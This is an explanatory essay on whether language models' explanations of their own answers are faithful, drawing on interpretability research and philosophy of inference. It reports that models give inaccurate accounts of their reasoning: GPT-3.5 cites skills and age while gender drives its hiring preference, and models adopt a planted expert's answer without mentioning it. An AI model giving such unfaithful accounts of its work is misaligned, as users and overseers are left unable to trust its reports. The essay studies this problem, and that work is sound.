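# Do language models' explanations of their own answers favor satisfying stories over probable truths?

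## What a self-explanation is and what would make it true

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the reply is usually fluent and reasonable. That reply is a self-explanation, the model's own statement of why it gave an answer or took an action. People rely on self-explanations for different purposes. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) lists debugging a model's behavior, judging whether its stated reasons are the real ones, and giving a user a justification to read and trust. All of these uses assume some connection between the explanation and whatever produced the answer. To check for that connection, we first need to know what the explanation should be right about.

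### How a model comes to give reasons

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it takes in all the text so far, performs billions of arithmetic operations on it, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. The same process produces both the answer "B" and the explanation that begins "I chose B because".

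The loop's output depends on training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum conversations continue (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). Developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good responses. In preference training, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Preference training commonly uses reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely when it earns a reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes both this variety of reinforcement learning and a newer one, in which a fixed rule replaces human judgments by comparing the model's output with a reference answer. The newer variety suits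 mathematics and code.

In their standard form, none of these stages compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer. According to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), the training procedure for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, even removed the reasoning before evaluation. Pretraining does supply a huge number of explanations that people wrote about their own answers, and a model can learn to produce similar text.

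Reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is called a chain of thought, and a self-explanation that it writes after the answer is called a post-hoc rationale. Sun (2026), in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the two as different sequences of draws from a probability distribution. With a chain of thought, the model draws reasoning r from p(r | x), where x is the question, and then an answer y from p(y | x, r). With a post-hoc rationale, it draws the answer from p(y | x) and then an explanation z from p(z | x, y).

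A post-hoc rationale cannot have caused the answer y, because y is already in the text when the model writes the rationale, but a chain of thought comes first and can affect y. In an affordable-housing experiment in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), asking models for a rationale before the answer changed between one-fifth and more than one-third of the choices under study. Asking for reasons can therefore change the decision itself. But a model may also give the same answer whatever reasoning it writes first.

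### Right, plausible, faithful

The standard vocabulary for judging explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), in which the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating two properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Both are distinct from whether the output is correct.

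An invented case shows how all of these differ. Suppose a model is asked which of two cities is the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and picks whichever city is listed first. Eftekharizadeh notes that real models do have some preference for early options.

| Order of the options | Answer | Explanation | Right answer? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, Sydney | Canberra | "Canberra starts with a C, like 'capital'." | Yes | No | No |
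| Sydney, Canberra | Sydney | "Sydney is Australia's best-known city and its financial center." | No | Yes, to many readers | No |
| Sydney, Canberra | Sydney | "Sydney came first in the list." | No | No | Yes |

The explanation in the last row, "Sydney came first in the list," counts as implausible because it gives nobody a reason to think that Sydney is the capital. A reader who knows that models favor early options could still fully believe that this is why the model chose Sydney. Jacovi and Goldberg's later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), uses plausibility in the same sense, defining an explanation as plausible if it is convincing with regard to the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation faithful.

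The explanation about Sydney's fame is dangerous because it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. The judge may be worse off with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than with none.

Because of this distinction, people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the reasoning that leads to the correct answer doesn't work either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to include the faulty reasoning behind it.

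An explanation can help people make better decisions and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight would be a false account of how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation short of the full computation can be perfectly faithful, since it has to simplify, and they call for grading explanations by how faithful they are rather than labeling them faithful or unfaithful.

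### Three things an explanation can be true of

"The process that produced the answer" is still vague, and whether an explanation is true can depend on what the phrase means. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Asked how it got there, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when the researchers traced the model's internal activity, they found that one path through the network estimated the sum while a parallel path worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95.

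The model's explanation correctly implies that the answer depended on both numbers. It is wrong about the computation, because it describes carrying a 1 and the tracing found a different procedure. Carrying the 1 is still a valid way to show that 36 and 59 make 95. A self-explanation can therefore be right or wrong about three things: input dependence (which features of the prompt the answer depended on), internal computation (what happened inside the model), and support (which considerations count in favor of the answer). Faithfulness concerns input dependence and internal computation. Support depends on the subject under discussion, not on how the model reached its answer.

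Input dependence is the easiest to test, because the tester only has to change the prompt and ask again, without access to the model's internals. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with some attractive traits. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74 percent of the time. Its explanations cited traits, skills and age, but never gender. The researchers then swapped only the genders. If the explanations had been faithful, the 26-year-old, now a man, should have stayed ahead. Instead, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time, and its explanations still didn't mention gender. One sample explanation from before the swap credited the 26-year-old woman with problem-solving skills, while one from after it credited the 54-year-old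 woman with age and experience.

Matton and colleagues turn this kind of test into a number:

- For each concept in a question, such as the candidates' ages, they change its value and measure how far the model's distribution of answers moves. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Averaged over the possible changes, it gives the concept's causal effect.
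- They estimate the probability that the model's explanations present that concept as an influence.
- The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between the two lists. It is high when the explanations tend to cite the concepts that move the answer and pass over those that do not.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object to this method in *From Plausible to Actionable* because a model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, removing a comma can change an answer, and an artificially edited prompt may cause behavior that the original would not. Matton and colleagues address the variation between runs by sampling repeatedly. Sensitivity to trivial edits is harder to remove. It seems unlikely to explain why a model still prefers the woman after the two candidates' genders are swapped, but it could easily hide a small effect. Still, the test gives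 a definite result that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. An explanation that correctly identifies which parts of the prompt affect the answer should also help a reader predict the model's answers to altered prompts, a property that researchers call simulatability.

It is harder to check an explanation against the model's internal computation. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can record every operation it performs, but nobody has an agreed way to translate billions of operations into a list of reasons to compare with the explanation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) states that, without a ground truth for the model's underlying reasoning, there is no gold-standard measure of a chain of thought's faithfulness, and all existing measures are proxies.

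The tracing tools help, but Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools, and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work to understand. The results are also mixed. The full paper behind the addition example, on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, also reports a medical test of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and raised liver enzymes, and asked for the one further symptom worth checking. The model answered "visual disturbances" and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found internal features representing preeclampsia, although the prompt never mentioned it by name. When they suppressed those features, the model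 instead suggested a symptom of a different illness. On that point at least, the explanation matched what the tools detected.

Other researchers have tried to obtain a ground truth by asking narrower questions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe, among other things, what happens to an output when an experimenter replaces one piece of internal activity with activity from a different prompt. The experimenter can check the description by making the replacement and observing the output. But a correct description of one such replacement is a much narrower claim than "I recommended her because of her experience".

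Eftekharizadeh's experiments show that a promising internal measurement can mislead. Each prompt included a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert. The models often adopted that answer, but their post-hoc rationales rarely mentioned the expert. The text alone doesn't show whether a model used the expert's opinion in writing its rationale. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern of internal activity that almost perfectly tracked which option the expert had named (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Altering this pattern shifted the model's output at the point where the explanation begins. But altering a second pattern, fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels so that it carried no information about the expert's choice, produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the connection between the expert's opinion and the explanation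 is "not established", which leaves open that it exists.

Support has a longer history in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favor an act from the reasons for which somebody does it. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt minister might do so because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then cites child obesity, she gives a reason that favors the tax but isn't the reason she introduced it.

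A similar gap can exist in a language model even if the model has no motives. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) observes that a model asked why it gave an answer justifies the answer at the level of content and does not trace its internal activations. Such a justification can be sound, and a reader can check it against the world. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using self-explanations in roughly this way, as arguments to weigh. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is in slight tension with their advice, because a good argument for a diagnosis is good no matter who or what produced it. But a false report of why a hiring model ranked one nurse above another does harm even if every reason in it is respectable.

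### Explaining an answer and explaining an event

A doctor might ask a model why a pregnant patient has certain symptoms, or why it suggested checking her vision. The model could answer both questions with "because this looks like preeclampsia". As an answer to the first question, this is a claim about the patient, which an examination can support or refute. As an answer to the second, it is a claim about why the model made its suggestion, and it can be true even if the patient turns out to have gallstones.

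Many studies test how well models explain events in the world, including other people's behavior, rather than their own answers. These studies can reveal a general preference for certain kinds of explanation, but they cannot show by themselves whether a self-explanation is faithful. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) examines models that explain human choices and argues that a model can predict a choice and give a believable rationale for it without having identified what caused it. Wang adds that a reasoning trace could be faithful to the model's own computation and still be wrong about the person. Conversely, a model might explain very well why a bridge collapsed or why a shopper chose the cheaper brand, yet be unreliable about why it gave its own last answer.

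The philosopher of science Peter Lipton distinguished an explanation's loveliness, which is how much understanding it would give if it were true, from its likeliness, which is how probable it is given all the evidence. For self-explanations, the question is whether a language model has learned to explain its answers in ways that favor the explanation readers would find most satisfying over the one most likely to be true of what the answer depended on and how the model reached it.

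## Satisfying explanations and probable explanations

Lipton drew his distinction while studying how people infer causes from evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals. In its example, someone comes into the kitchen in the morning, finds breadcrumbs, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton on the table, and concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar might have stopped to eat, or a housemate might have staged the scene, but those explanations seem contrived. A person who wants to know why a model gave an answer is usually in a similar position, because she can see the output but has to infer what produced it.

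### Generating candidates and choosing the best

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced the term "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. According to *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter on how scientists interpret experiments, Harman mainly wanted to show that generalizing from observed cases is one form of this inference. For example, seeing many black ravens justifies believing that all ravens are black only if the truth of that belief would best explain why all the ravens seen so far were black. Harman held that a reasoner must reject the rival hypotheses before accepting one, but he wrote only two sentences on how to compare them. He suggested asking which is simpler, more plausible, and less ad hoc (less obviously added to get around a difficulty), and which explains more.

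Lipton worked the idea out in much more detail. Dellsén's *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation* summarizes Lipton's version as a two-step process in which people generate a limited set of competing explanations, then infer the best one if it is good enough. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives the reasons for these qualifications. Scientists can only choose among explanations that somebody has proposed. They sometimes accept two compatible explanations of the same thing, and they sometimes accept none because even the best one is poor.

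If nobody has thought of the true explanation, the reasoner is choosing from what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called a bad lot, and careful choosing won't help. Even if the true explanation is among the candidates, the reasoner may still choose the wrong one, depending on what counts as the "best" explanation.

### Lovely and likely

The "best" explanation could mean either the likeliest or the loveliest. Lipton's example of an explanation that is likely but not lovely is that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power". This is almost certainly true but teaches us almost nothing, because "dormative power" just means a power to cause sleep.

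A conspiracy theory can be a lovely explanation without being a likely one. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) describes two people who pick and eat wild mushrooms and fall violently ill a few hours later. The obvious explanation is that the mushrooms were poisonous. Another is that the mushrooms were harmless and CIA agents had poisoned the wine the two drank with dinner. If true, this would explain the illness perfectly, and Gijsbers considers it just as lovely as the mushroom explanation, but hardly anyone would believe it. A grander conspiracy theory might be even lovelier, because one secret plan would account for many events that otherwise look unrelated.

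Lipton argues that inference to the best explanation has to mean inference to the loveliest explanation, because telling people to infer the likeliest one doesn't explain how they work out which one that is. He proposes that they use loveliness as a guide. On his tentative list, an explanation is lovelier if it covers more kinds of phenomena, is more precise, describes a mechanism, unifies facts that seemed separate, or simplifies our picture of the world.

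He adds that many questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", and that a good answer must cite something that made the difference. His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in nineteenth-century Vienna whose hospital had two maternity wards. Far more women in one ward were catching childbed fever, an often fatal illness. Overcrowding or bad food could not explain the difference if both wards had them. Semmelweis eventually noticed that only in the ward with more fever did medical students examine women straight after dissecting corpses. He had the students disinfect their hands, and the fever declined. Matton and colleagues reasoned similarly when they swapped the genders of two nursing candidates.

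Gijsbers doubts that loveliness had anything to do with Semmelweis's success. Semmelweis had earlier hypothesized that a priest caused the fever by frightening the women as he walked through the ward on his way to the dying. The fever continued after Semmelweis had the priest take another route, which made the hypothesis improbable, however much understanding it would have given. On this reading, Semmelweis looked for an explanation to decide what to test, then based his beliefs on the results. That seems right about the final step, and it fits the experiments on language models, where a researcher may get an idea from a satisfying story but needs an intervention to confirm it.

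Lipton also argues that loveliness guides people's judgments. The hypotheses that scientists judge most likely tend to be the ones that would give the most understanding. If scientists select hypotheses for their loveliness, that would explain the match, much as natural selection explains why organisms fit their environments. But it would only explain why scientists' beliefs are lovely, since a community that always picked the loveliest hypothesis would end up with lovely beliefs whether or not they were true.

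### Hungerford's objection and Voltaire's objection

In the 2004 edition of his book, Lipton named two objections to his own view. Walker (2008), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Science*, calls them the most serious challenges to that view.

Hungerford's objection is named after Margaret Wolfe Hungerford, the novelist usually credited with the line "beauty is in the eye of the beholder". If loveliness is a matter of taste, two people with the same evidence could find different explanations lovely, and loveliness could not guide either of them to the truth. Lipton replies that good inference also varies, because people have different evidence and background beliefs and weigh evidence differently, so an accurate account of inference should allow for variation. He thinks much of the remaining disagreement is harmless because people are asking about different contrasts. A rise in temperature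 explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Someone asking why the glass didn't break will want a different cause, and both answers can be true.

Voltaire's objection is harder to answer. His novel *Candide* mocks the doctrine that we live in the best of all possible worlds, and Lipton's critic asks why we should suppose that we live in the loveliest. Even if everybody agreed on which explanation was loveliest, it could still be false. Lipton replies that this is a version of David Hume's problem of induction. Any inference that goes beyond the evidence might fail, and we cannot use the past success of such inferences to show that they will keep working, because that argument is itself an inference of the same kind. He writes in the 2004 book that the success of induction is "miraculous or inexplicable on any account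 of how it ..." (quoted in Lewens 2008, *In Memoriam*). He concludes that inference to the loveliest explanation is no worse off than its competitors.

Walker finds both replies inadequate because they describe how people reason, while the objections concern how people should reason. Walker also thinks that a link between loveliness and truth needs more defense than a link between past and future cases, and one can ask for that defense without being a skeptic about all induction. The blog post *Lipton on Inference to the Best Explanation* (2010), by a philosopher whose doctoral work Lipton supervised, points out another difficulty. Lipton can answer Voltaire by requiring an explanation to be fairly credible before it counts as lovely. But the more such requirements he adds, the closer he comes to saying that people infer likely explanations because they are likely.

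Walker's own solution draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Scientists in a field learn what a good explanation looks like from the same worked examples, so loveliness isn't a matter of individual taste. The theories behind those examples get closer to the truth over time, and so the scientists' sense of what is lovely does too.

If Walker is right, loveliness is a good guide in fields where people have long corrected their standards of explanation against the facts. Readers of models' self-explanations have had little chance to do this. They learned what counts as a good reason for a diagnosis from medicine, and why somebody might give an answer from dealing with people. Neither medicine nor experience with people would lead them to expect the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

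Psychologists have found mixed evidence on how much the appeal of an explanation misleads people. In studies reviewed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who could think of an explanation for a possible event tended to overestimate its probability, and in some situations people greatly overestimated the probability of simpler explanations. But in other experiments, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations judged probabilities more accurately. An explanation's appeal might therefore be a useful guide in some subjects and a bad one in others, and evidence from one subject does not settle the question for another.

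### The cost of detail

There is also a mathematical reason for loveliness and likeliness to come apart. For any two claims A and B, the probability that both are true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. No probability is greater than 1, so P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a model recommended a nurse because of her experience. Suppose also that, if it did, there is a 0.3 chance that it did so by inferring that experienced nurses stay calm in emergencies. The longer explanation describes a mechanism and gives more understanding, but its probability is only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

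Gijsbers gives the example of a man carrying red roses. One explanation is that he wants to surprise his girlfriend. Another is that he wanted to surprise her and bought tickets to a Euripides play, then remembered that she hates Euripides, could not get a refund, and had only enough cash left for the cheapest flowers in the shop. The long story is lovelier because it explains why he has roses rather than a gold ring or an expensive bouquet. It is also less probable, because it requires the short one to be true along with several further details.

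People often mistake a satisfying description for a probable one. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. The added detail made the description fit her better but also made it less probable.

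Van Fraassen turned the point into a general objection, arguing that a better explanation has to be more informative and that a more informative theory cannot be more likely to be true, so looking for good explanations leads away from probable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this clearly holds only when one theory extends the other, as the long story about the roses extends the short one. Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's older ether theory make the same predictions, but neither extends the other. Physicists generally consider Einstein's the better explanation, and nothing in the formula makes it less probable. Lipton would add that a vague explanation and a detailed one often don't compete. A chemist can accept that opium has a power to cause sleep and also accept an account of the molecules responsible.

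The formula therefore implies that a model's detailed explanation of its own answer deserves no more credit than the explanation's least detailed part. But readers can't use the formula to choose between two rival accounts, such as "the model weighed the evidence" and "the model favors whichever option comes first". For that, they need to ask how well each account fits what the model does.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

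Bayes' rule shows how to update the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if H is true. The result, P(H | E), corresponds to what Lipton calls likeliness. Comparing two hypotheses only requires multiplying each one's prior by its likelihood and seeing which product is larger.

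Dellsén argues that explanatory reasoning can be a shortcut to this comparison. In his example, a detective finds a woman shot dead in her apartment, with no suicide note. Her brother reported the death. The detective considers three hypotheses: the brother shot her, she shot herself, or the brother hired an assassin. The suicide hypothesis has a lower likelihood because it doesn't explain the missing note, and the assassin hypothesis has a lower prior because hired killers are rare. The detective can see without calculating anything that the best explanation is that the brother shot her.

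Lipton, too, thought that explanatory reasoning and Bayes' rule usually agree. When they disagreed, he sided with Bayes' rule, according to a review of his book *Inference to the Best Explanation* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. The reviewers complain that this reduces loveliness to an auxiliary device. His position does at least establish which should give way when the two conflict, as they do in the following invented case.

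A model answers a multiple-choice question by picking option A, which came first in the list. There are two hypotheses about why:

- H1: it weighed the evidence and found that A had the most support.
- H2: it favors whichever option comes first.

Suppose a fairly trusting reader gives H1 a prior of 0.8 and H2 a prior of 0.2. She swaps the order of the options and asks again, and the model switches to the option that is now first. She gives this switch a probability of 0.05 if the model weighed the evidence and 0.9 if it favors the first option.

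| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the flip | Prior × probability of the flip | Probability after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: weighed the evidence | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.22 ≈ 0.18 |
| H2: favors the first option | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82 |

One swap has raised the probability of H2 from 20 percent to about 82 percent. The flip is 18 times as probable under H2 as under H1, so H2 would now be more probable than H1 even if the reader had given it a prior of only 6 percent. If the model had kept its original choice, the probability of H2 would have fallen below 3 percent. The calculation assumes that H1 and H2 are the only possibilities, so it leaves out others, such as that the model was close to guessing.

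H1 is still the more satisfying story because, if true, it would connect the answer to the subject of the question and help the reader see why A might be correct. H2, like the explanation that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive power", adds nothing to her knowledge of the subject.

Lipton could reasonably reply that a reader who has seen both orderings can ask why the model chose one option the first time and the other the second time. Only H2 explains that contrast, so by Lipton's own standard it has become the lovelier explanation for that reader. But most people who read a self-explanation have seen only one prompt and one answer. They have no contrast to explain, so H1 remains the most attractive explanation to them.

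The model's own explanation, however well written, provides almost no evidence about why it chose A if it would probably have written the same thing in either case. Suppose that, before swapping anything, the reader asks the model why it chose A, and it writes that it weighed the evidence. Suppose a model that did weigh the evidence would write this with probability 0.95, and a model that favors the first option would write it with probability 0.9, because it has learned that people justify answers this way. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the probability of H2 falls only from 0.20 to 0.19. Lipton made the same point about evidence in general. In a passage that Lewens quotes, he says that his prediction of rain is strong only insofar as his evidence would have been different if it were not going to rain.

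The figure of 0.9 is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If a model that favored the first option would usually write that it had done so, the statement "I weighed the evidence" would be strong evidence for H1. Researchers can measure how often models write the respectable explanation when it is false.

### The argument about language models

Lipton wrote about people explaining the world, but others have since brought his terms to language models, among them Chacón Sartori. The worry about self-explanations can be set out as an argument with three premises:

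1. Training and readers select self-explanations for their appeal.
2. Appeal is a poor guide to what caused a model's answer.
3. The true cause is often not among the explanations considered.

Therefore, self-explanations tend to satisfy readers more than they inform them about why the model gave its answer.

"Appeal" covers both loveliness and plausibility. An explanation can be lovely but implausible, like the story of the poisoned wine, or plausible but unlovely, like the dormitive power of opium. A person who rates a chatbot's responses probably rewards both to some degree. The explanations a model has "considered" are those it has a reasonable chance of writing in response to a given question, even if it never lists them and picks one.

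The probability that the model gives the true explanation is q × s, where q is the probability that the true explanation is among the candidates and s is the probability that the model selects it if it is there. Premise 3 holds that q is low, and premises 1 and 2 together give a reason to think that s is low. If q were 0.5 and s were 0.6, the model would give the true explanation 30 percent of the time. A weaker form of the argument can therefore hold without one of its premises. Selecting for appeal could pass over the true explanation even if it were always among the candidates, and perfect selection would still fail whenever the true explanation was missing.

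Premise 1 makes a causal claim, so the best evidence would come from changing the training. Researchers could pair a true but dull explanation of an answer with a false but attractive one, and see which one raters choose or a reward model scores higher. They could also compare a model's explanations before and after preference training. The premise gains support if the explanations become more convincing but no more faithful. It loses support if raters reliably reward the true explanation, or if developers train a model by checking its explanations against its behavior. If a model already writes attractive false explanations after pretraining alone, preference training cannot be the original cause. The model might still have learned this from human writing, which people also select for its appeal.

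To test premise 2, researchers need to measure each explanation's appeal and faithfulness separately. Readers rate its appeal without knowing how the model behaves, and an experiment, such as swapping the options, measures its faithfulness. A weak correlation between the two supports the premise, and a strong positive one counts against it. The premise could be false, because readers judge plausibility partly by asking what is probable, and they might be good at it. The comparison also has to be between explanations of the same answer by the same model, because more capable models might write explanations that are both more appealing and more faithful. That would produce a correlation across models even if appeal didn't help a reader choose the more faithful of two explanations from the same model.

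Premise 3 is easiest to test when the experimenter already knows the cause of an answer, for example because she planted a hint in the prompt and confirmed that removing it changes the answer. She can then ask for an explanation many times and count how often the model mentions the hint. If it almost never does, that supports the premise. If it mentions the hint in a fair share of the samples, the true explanation was available, and the problem is how the model or its readers choose among explanations. A model might also omit the hint when asked an open question but pick it correctly from a list. In that case, someone else could add the missing explanation to the set of candidates.

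## When the true explanation is not among the candidates

The premise that the explanations considered for an answer often omit its true cause comes from van Fraassen's objection to inference to the best explanation. Dellsén illustrates it in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* with an example adapted from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and her cheese disappears. She considers an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life, but she does not think of a mouse. The prank is the best of the three explanations she considers, but it is still very improbable.

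### Van Fraassen's argument

Van Fraassen published the argument in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), and Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, quotes the main passage. It comes down to four claims:

1. Inference to the best explanation selects the best of the explanations that somebody has proposed.
2. To believe an explanation is at least to think it more likely true than not.
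3. The best explanation in a set can be true only if the set contains a true one, so it cannot be more probable than that.
4. Comparing the explanations in a set with one another does not show whether the set contains a true one.

Believing the winner therefore requires a separate reason to think that the truth is probably in the set. The winner is true with probability q × s, where q is the probability that the set contains the truth and s is the probability that the judge picks the truth when it is there. A flawless judge, with s = 1, is still right only as often as the set contains the truth. Even if q and s are both 0.7, the winner is slightly more likely to be false than true, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

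The argument claims only that the true explanation may be missing, not that it usually is. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen himself, stress that our best theory only "may well be" the best of a bad lot. Anyone who treats the inference as compelling has to assume what they call privilege, meaning that people are somehow predisposed to hit on the right hypotheses.

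Van Fraassen also made a bolder argument. Many theories that nobody has formulated would explain the evidence as well as our best one does, and most of them must be false. If we know nothing else that bears on whether ours is true, we should treat it as a random member of this mostly false group. A defender of explanatory inference would reply that we do know something else. The modest argument, which is the one that matters for language models, doesn't depend on the assumption that we don't.

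### Replies and rejoinders

Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, describes such arguments as an intermediate skepticism, on which scientists have considerable powers of inference but still cannot rationally believe their theories. He tried to show that this position is unstable. Scientists rank theories using their background beliefs, so their rankings can be reliable only if those beliefs are mostly true. Scientists reached those beliefs by proposing and ranking earlier theories, so they must have proposed true ones fairly often.

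Dellsén replies that ranking theories "reliably" can mean ranking them reliably by how well the evidence supports them or by how close they are to the truth. When Alfred Wegener proposed in the early twentieth century that continents drift, the evidence favored fixed continents, partly because it indicated that continents could not move as fast as his theory required. Geologists who preferred fixed continents judged the evidence correctly, even though continents do move. People can rank theories correctly by the evidence even if their background beliefs are false, but they can only rank them by closeness to the truth by relying on evidence, which is sometimes misleading.

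Lipton's other reply is to compare an explanation with its own denial instead of with other explanations. One of the two has to be true, so the pair cannot be a bad lot. A denial, however, usually explains nothing. If you come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables, "somebody broke in" explains what you find, but its denial, "nobody broke in", does not. By this standard, any explanation would beat its denial, even a silly one. To avoid this, Lipton suggested first showing that some more specific explanation, such as a break-in at noon, beats "nobody broke in". Dellsén points out that this comparison is no easier to make than the original one.

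In *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, Iranzo (2001) also finds Lipton's case unconvincing, but calls van Fraassen's argument a non sequitur. Iranzo rejects the assumption that we must compare an explanation with its rivals to be justified in believing it.

Schupbach argues that inferring the best of the available explanations isn't a bad rule just because the true one may be missing. Suppose Bill comes home late, knocks things over and slurs his words. He might be drunk, have a new cognitive disorder, or be pretending, and the best of these explanations is that he is drunk. If all three are false, Schupbach doesn't blame the rule for the bad list, just as logicians don't reject a valid form of argument because somebody used it with a false premise.

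Dellsén answers that the candidate explanations are not premises. The woman with the missing cheese has two premises. One is what she has heard and seen, and the other is that a prank is the best explanation she has thought of. Both are true, but her conclusion is almost certainly false, which can't happen in a valid deductive argument. Schupbach could insist on judging the rule only in cases where the list contains the true explanation, but then some terrible arguments would pass, such as concluding that a source's tenth hypothesis must be true because its other nine turned out to be false.

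Dellsén's argument seems stronger to me, but the disagreement hardly matters for self-explanations. Schupbach concedes that the objection may be a good one against particular people who keep starting the inference from bad lists of candidates. That concession is enough here, because a reader who asks a model for its reasons wants to know whether the explanations that particular model tends to write include the true one.

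Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, accepts that the usual rule fails and repairs it. He distinguishes easy bad lots from hard ones. In an easy bad lot, the reasoner could have thought of the missing explanation. For example, a man finds a mess in the kitchen, is angry with one of his two roommates, and blames him without considering the other. In a hard bad lot, the reasoner has been careful but may still be unable to find the truth. Suppose someone searches a poorly understood forest for Bigfoot by day and night, in summer and winter, and leaves hidden cameras. The best explanation for finding nothing is that Bigfoot isn't there. But if she keeps finding surprises in the forest, she knows too little about it to be sure that this will remain the best explanation.

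Under Davey's repaired rule, one may believe an explanation only if one can justifiably believe both that it is the best of those easily available and that it would remain the best if inquiry freely continued. Davey draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo to explain how the second condition can be met even though nobody can list explanations that nobody has thought of. A good experiment can eliminate a whole class of explanations, including unknown ones, just as a detective can rule out every suspect over six feet tall with one test, without knowing who they all are.

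He admits that this raises a new objection. Evidence strong enough to satisfy the rule may already justify the explanation directly, which would make the inference unnecessary.

Dellsén, in *Explanatory Consolidation*, doubts that anyone could apply a rule requiring an explanation to be good enough as well as the best. Astronomers could tell that a sun-centered solar system was simpler than an Earth-centered one, but nobody has a scale for measuring the simplicity of either one alone. He proposes that an explanation becomes good enough gradually, as evidence accumulates and attempts to find a better one fail. Dellsén and Davey therefore both ask for what van Fraassen said was missing, a reason to think that no better explanation lies outside the set of candidates.

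### The reasons people write down

A model learns to explain its answers largely from text in which people explain themselves and one another. Whether that text contains the true explanation depends on the task. Doctors often write that a case looks like preeclampsia, and when Claude 3.5 Haiku gave that reason, its internal features matched it. People also write a lot about gender bias in hiring, but mostly as accusations or research findings. Few write "I preferred her because she is a woman", so a model that did prefer the woman for that reason has seen few first-person examples of that explanation.

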